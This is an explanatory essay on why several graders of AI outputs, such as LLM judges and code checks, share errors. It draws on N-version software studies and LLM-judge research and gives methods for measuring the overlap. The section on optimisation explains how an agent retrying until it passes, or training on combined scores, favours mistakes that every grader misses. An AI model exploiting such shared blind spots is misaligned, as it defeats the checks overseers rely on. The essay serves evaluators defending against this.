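In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' studies that reported failure rates, though one of those studies may have used deliberately difficult inputs. They also objected that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together, and that the critics hadn't tested independence statistically. A NASA-led group had since tested it with 20 programs, using a development method close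 to the one the critics favoured, and had also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson accepted that all the university experiments had limitations, including their own, which had students write programs of only a few hundred lines.

The same data also provide a defence of N-version programming. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that majority votes among three of the 27 programs were, on average, an order of magnitude more reliable than single programs. The published failure rates make the size of the benefit clearer:

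| System | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | about 700 |
| Majority of three, on average | about 40 |
| Majority of three, if failures were independent | about 1 |

On average, groups of three programs had about 94% fewer failures than single programs, but still roughly 40 times as many as they would have had if the programs failed independently. Some groups were less reliable than some single programs. The experiment therefore gives little reason to avoid using several checks, though it is good evidence against multiplying their error rates to estimate the combined failure rate.

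### When some inputs are harder for everyone

Even programmers who never influence each other can produce programs that fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why. For each input, they consider the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. If two programs are drawn at random from that population, then:

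chance that both fail = (average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate across inputs

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so independence requires that too.

Suppose half of an agent's failures are obvious and half look convincing. Two model judges each wrongly accept 2% of the obvious failures and 38% of the convincing ones, or 20% of all failures. Within each group, their errors are independent. The judges therefore both accept 0.04% of the obvious failures (2% × 2%) and 14.44% of the convincing ones (38% × 38%), or about 7.2% of all failures.

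The formula gives the same answer. The square of the average is 0.20², or 4%. Each group's rate is 18 percentage points from the average, so the variance is 0.18², or 3.24%. If one judge accepts a failure, the failure is probably a convincing one, so the chance that the other judge also accepts it rises from 20% to 36%.

The gap widens in relative terms as evaluators add similar judges and require all of them to pass the output:

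| Judges | False acceptance if independent | False acceptance with easy and hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.4% |

In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a majority vote needs 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion. Five would be enough if the programs failed independently. On inputs where more than half of the possible programs fail, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, as happened with some criteria on RuVerBench.

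This is a serious weakness in the Swiss cheese picture of safety, in which the holes in different layers line up only occasionally. If the same convincing failures get past every check, adding another check of the same kind helps much less than the picture suggests.

Adding a different kind of check can help more. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to programs deliberately built by different methods, which may tend to fail on different inputs. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose evaluators replace one judge with a code check that wrongly accepts 38% of the failures that are obvious to the judge and 2% of those that are convincing to it. The code check's overall rate is still 20%, but only 0.76% of failures (2% × 38%) now get past both graders, well below the 4% expected if their errors were independent. Littlewood's *The impact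 of diversity upon common mode failures* likewise shows that forced diversity can in theory do better than independence. Evaluators have to measure whether real graders complement each other this well.

### Language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

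Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The measure also leaves out how often two models go wrong on the same question. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured that directly for nine judges from seven companies, on four tasks of 1,000 items each. In three tasks, the judges decided how sentences relate, and the right answer was the majority label from 100 people. In the fourth, they chose the better of two responses.

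Kohli calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, and converted the average into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = judges ÷ [1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation]

On the first task the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes.

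| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better response (RewardBench) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Without labels, evaluators can't tell which judge is best, so a panel can still protect them from choosing a bad one. But agreement among the judges was weaker evidence than it looked. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Many of those items are ambiguous, and a verdict that differs from most people's isn't always a mistake. Ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, though, because errors overlapped just as much on RewardBench,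 where the answers are more clear-cut.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. On MNLI, the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different ones. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step increased the overlap.

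Kohli also grouped the MNLI items by how much people disagreed about them, but the grouping explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the prediction for independent judges. This doesn't contradict Eckhardt and Lee's theory, in which an input is hard if the graders tend to get it wrong. The inputs that mislead language models may not be the ones people disagree about.

### A different design, the same errors

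A judge that works differently might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer but no explanation. They compared these with three ordinary model judges on 5,003 verdicts from seven human-labelled benchmarks.

For the main test, they took the 84 wrong verdicts in which the decision model Jev was most confident and checked whether the ordinary judges gave the same wrong answer. As a baseline, they counted how often each judge gave that answer on other outputs with the same criterion and human label. This baseline accounts for criteria on which the judges are all strict or all lenient.

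| Decision model | Ordinary judges that repeated its confident errors | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Perplexity's Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

Some of these "errors" may be faults in the labels or the instructions. Among outputs rated by several people, Jev made 72 confident errors, 62 of them on outputs the raters had disagreed about. The judges also used the researchers' versions of the rubrics, which may have left out conventions that the human raters knew. If so, clearer criteria could remove errors that a second judge would repeat.

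The overlap limited how much combining the models improved accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which a decision model handled the verdicts it was confident about and passed the rest to an ordinary judge. With the cheaper ordinary judges, the system was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight. It often cut costs by more than half, so a decision model can be a good, cheap substitute for a model judge without being a good second check.

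### What optimisation does to the overlap

So far the outputs have not been chosen to fool the graders, but an agent that retries until its work passes is more likely to submit a mistake that both graders miss. Suppose an agent solves a hard task on only 1% of attempts, and both graders A and B must pass its work. If the graders' errors are independent, one attempt has about a 5% chance of producing a bad output that both accept. If the agent can try 20 times and submit the first attempt that passes, the chance that it submits a bad output rises to 60%, even though the graders are as accurate as before. If the graders' errors overlap fully, the chance over 20 attempts is 95%.

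Training on the combined score can raise the joint false acceptance rate further, because it makes whatever passes more common. If 1% of a model's failures have a polished form that both graders always accept, and both accept 4% of the rest, the joint false acceptance rate is about 5%. If training raises the polished form to 80% of failures, the rate becomes 81%. When both graders must pass an output, an error that only one of them makes earns no reward, so training favours errors that they share.

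This argument rests on arithmetic, because none of the studies above trained a model against several graders. Kim and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about selection. When they used one model's answers to grade other models, the less accurate models got inflated scores because the grader marked wrong answers it shared with them as correct. Picking models by such a score favours those that make the same mistakes as the grader.

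Repairs can also leave shared errors behind. Suppose graders A and B check 100 bad outputs. A alone accepts 15, B alone accepts 20 and both accept five. An evaluator who investigates every disagreement will find 35 errors. Fixing them all lowers each grader's false acceptance rate to 5%, but the rate at which both accept a bad output stays at 5%. Knight and Leveson suggested that ordinary software testing might similarly remove the faults peculiar to one program and leave those that programs share. Evaluators therefore also need to read outputs that every grader accepted.

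### Which checks to pair

Two checks are likely to share fewer errors if they use different evidence. In the refund example, a second model judge from another company would assess the same message, whereas a database check doesn't depend on the message's wording. This is a reason to combine code, transcripts, final states and human review, but the studies by Kim, by Kohli, and by Rao and Callison-Burch all compared models with other models. How much less a code check's errors overlap with a model judge's has yet to be measured and will depend on the task.

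Pairing models with people may work better than pairing them with other models. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three sentence tasks. The comparison favours people, because their own majority defined the right answers.

Different evidence doesn't help if it has a common source. In τ-bench's banking tasks, for example, the same faulty code produced both the agent's database and the expected one. Two graders built from one mistaken answer key would also fail together, even if one were a program and the other a model.

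### Measuring the overlap

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail. Graders make mistakes far more often than such software fails, so a few hundred labels can reveal a lot about whether their errors are independent.

Evaluators should run both graders on the same outputs and have experts label them, then examine the unacceptable outputs separately from the acceptable ones. In this invented example, experts have found 200 outputs unacceptable:

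| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 24 | 16 |
| A rejects | 26 | 134 |

A wrongly accepts 40 of the 200 (20%) and B accepts 50 (25%), so independence predicts that both accept 10 (5%). They actually both accept 24, or 12%. The difference of 7 percentage points is the measure of error correlation given in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025). To get the 0-to-1 scale that Kohli uses, evaluators divide it by the spread of both graders' errors:

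correlation = (0.12 − 0.20 × 0.25) ÷ √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 0.40

Because A and B have different error rates, the correlation couldn't exceed 0.87 even if B accepted everything A did. The joint rate of 12% is therefore easier to interpret, and it is also the false acceptance rate when both graders must accept.

The 95% interval for that rate is about 8% to 17%, which excludes the 5% predicted by independence. With only 40 unacceptable outputs, the expected number of joint acceptances would be two under independence and about five at this rate, a difference that chance could easily produce. Kohli's estimates stabilised at around 200 items.

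If experts can't label that many failures, they can label a random sample of the outputs that passed every grader. If 10 out of 100 are bad, about 10% of the benchmark's passes are undeserved, regardless of the correlation between the graders. As with score corrections, evaluators need a new sample for each new model and after each round of training. They also need to count outputs from adversarial tests separately, because testers choose those outputs for their ability to pass.

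All these measurements miss any error that the experts and the graders both make, such as overlooking a spreadsheet's frozen numbers. The experts therefore need evidence that the graders didn't have.
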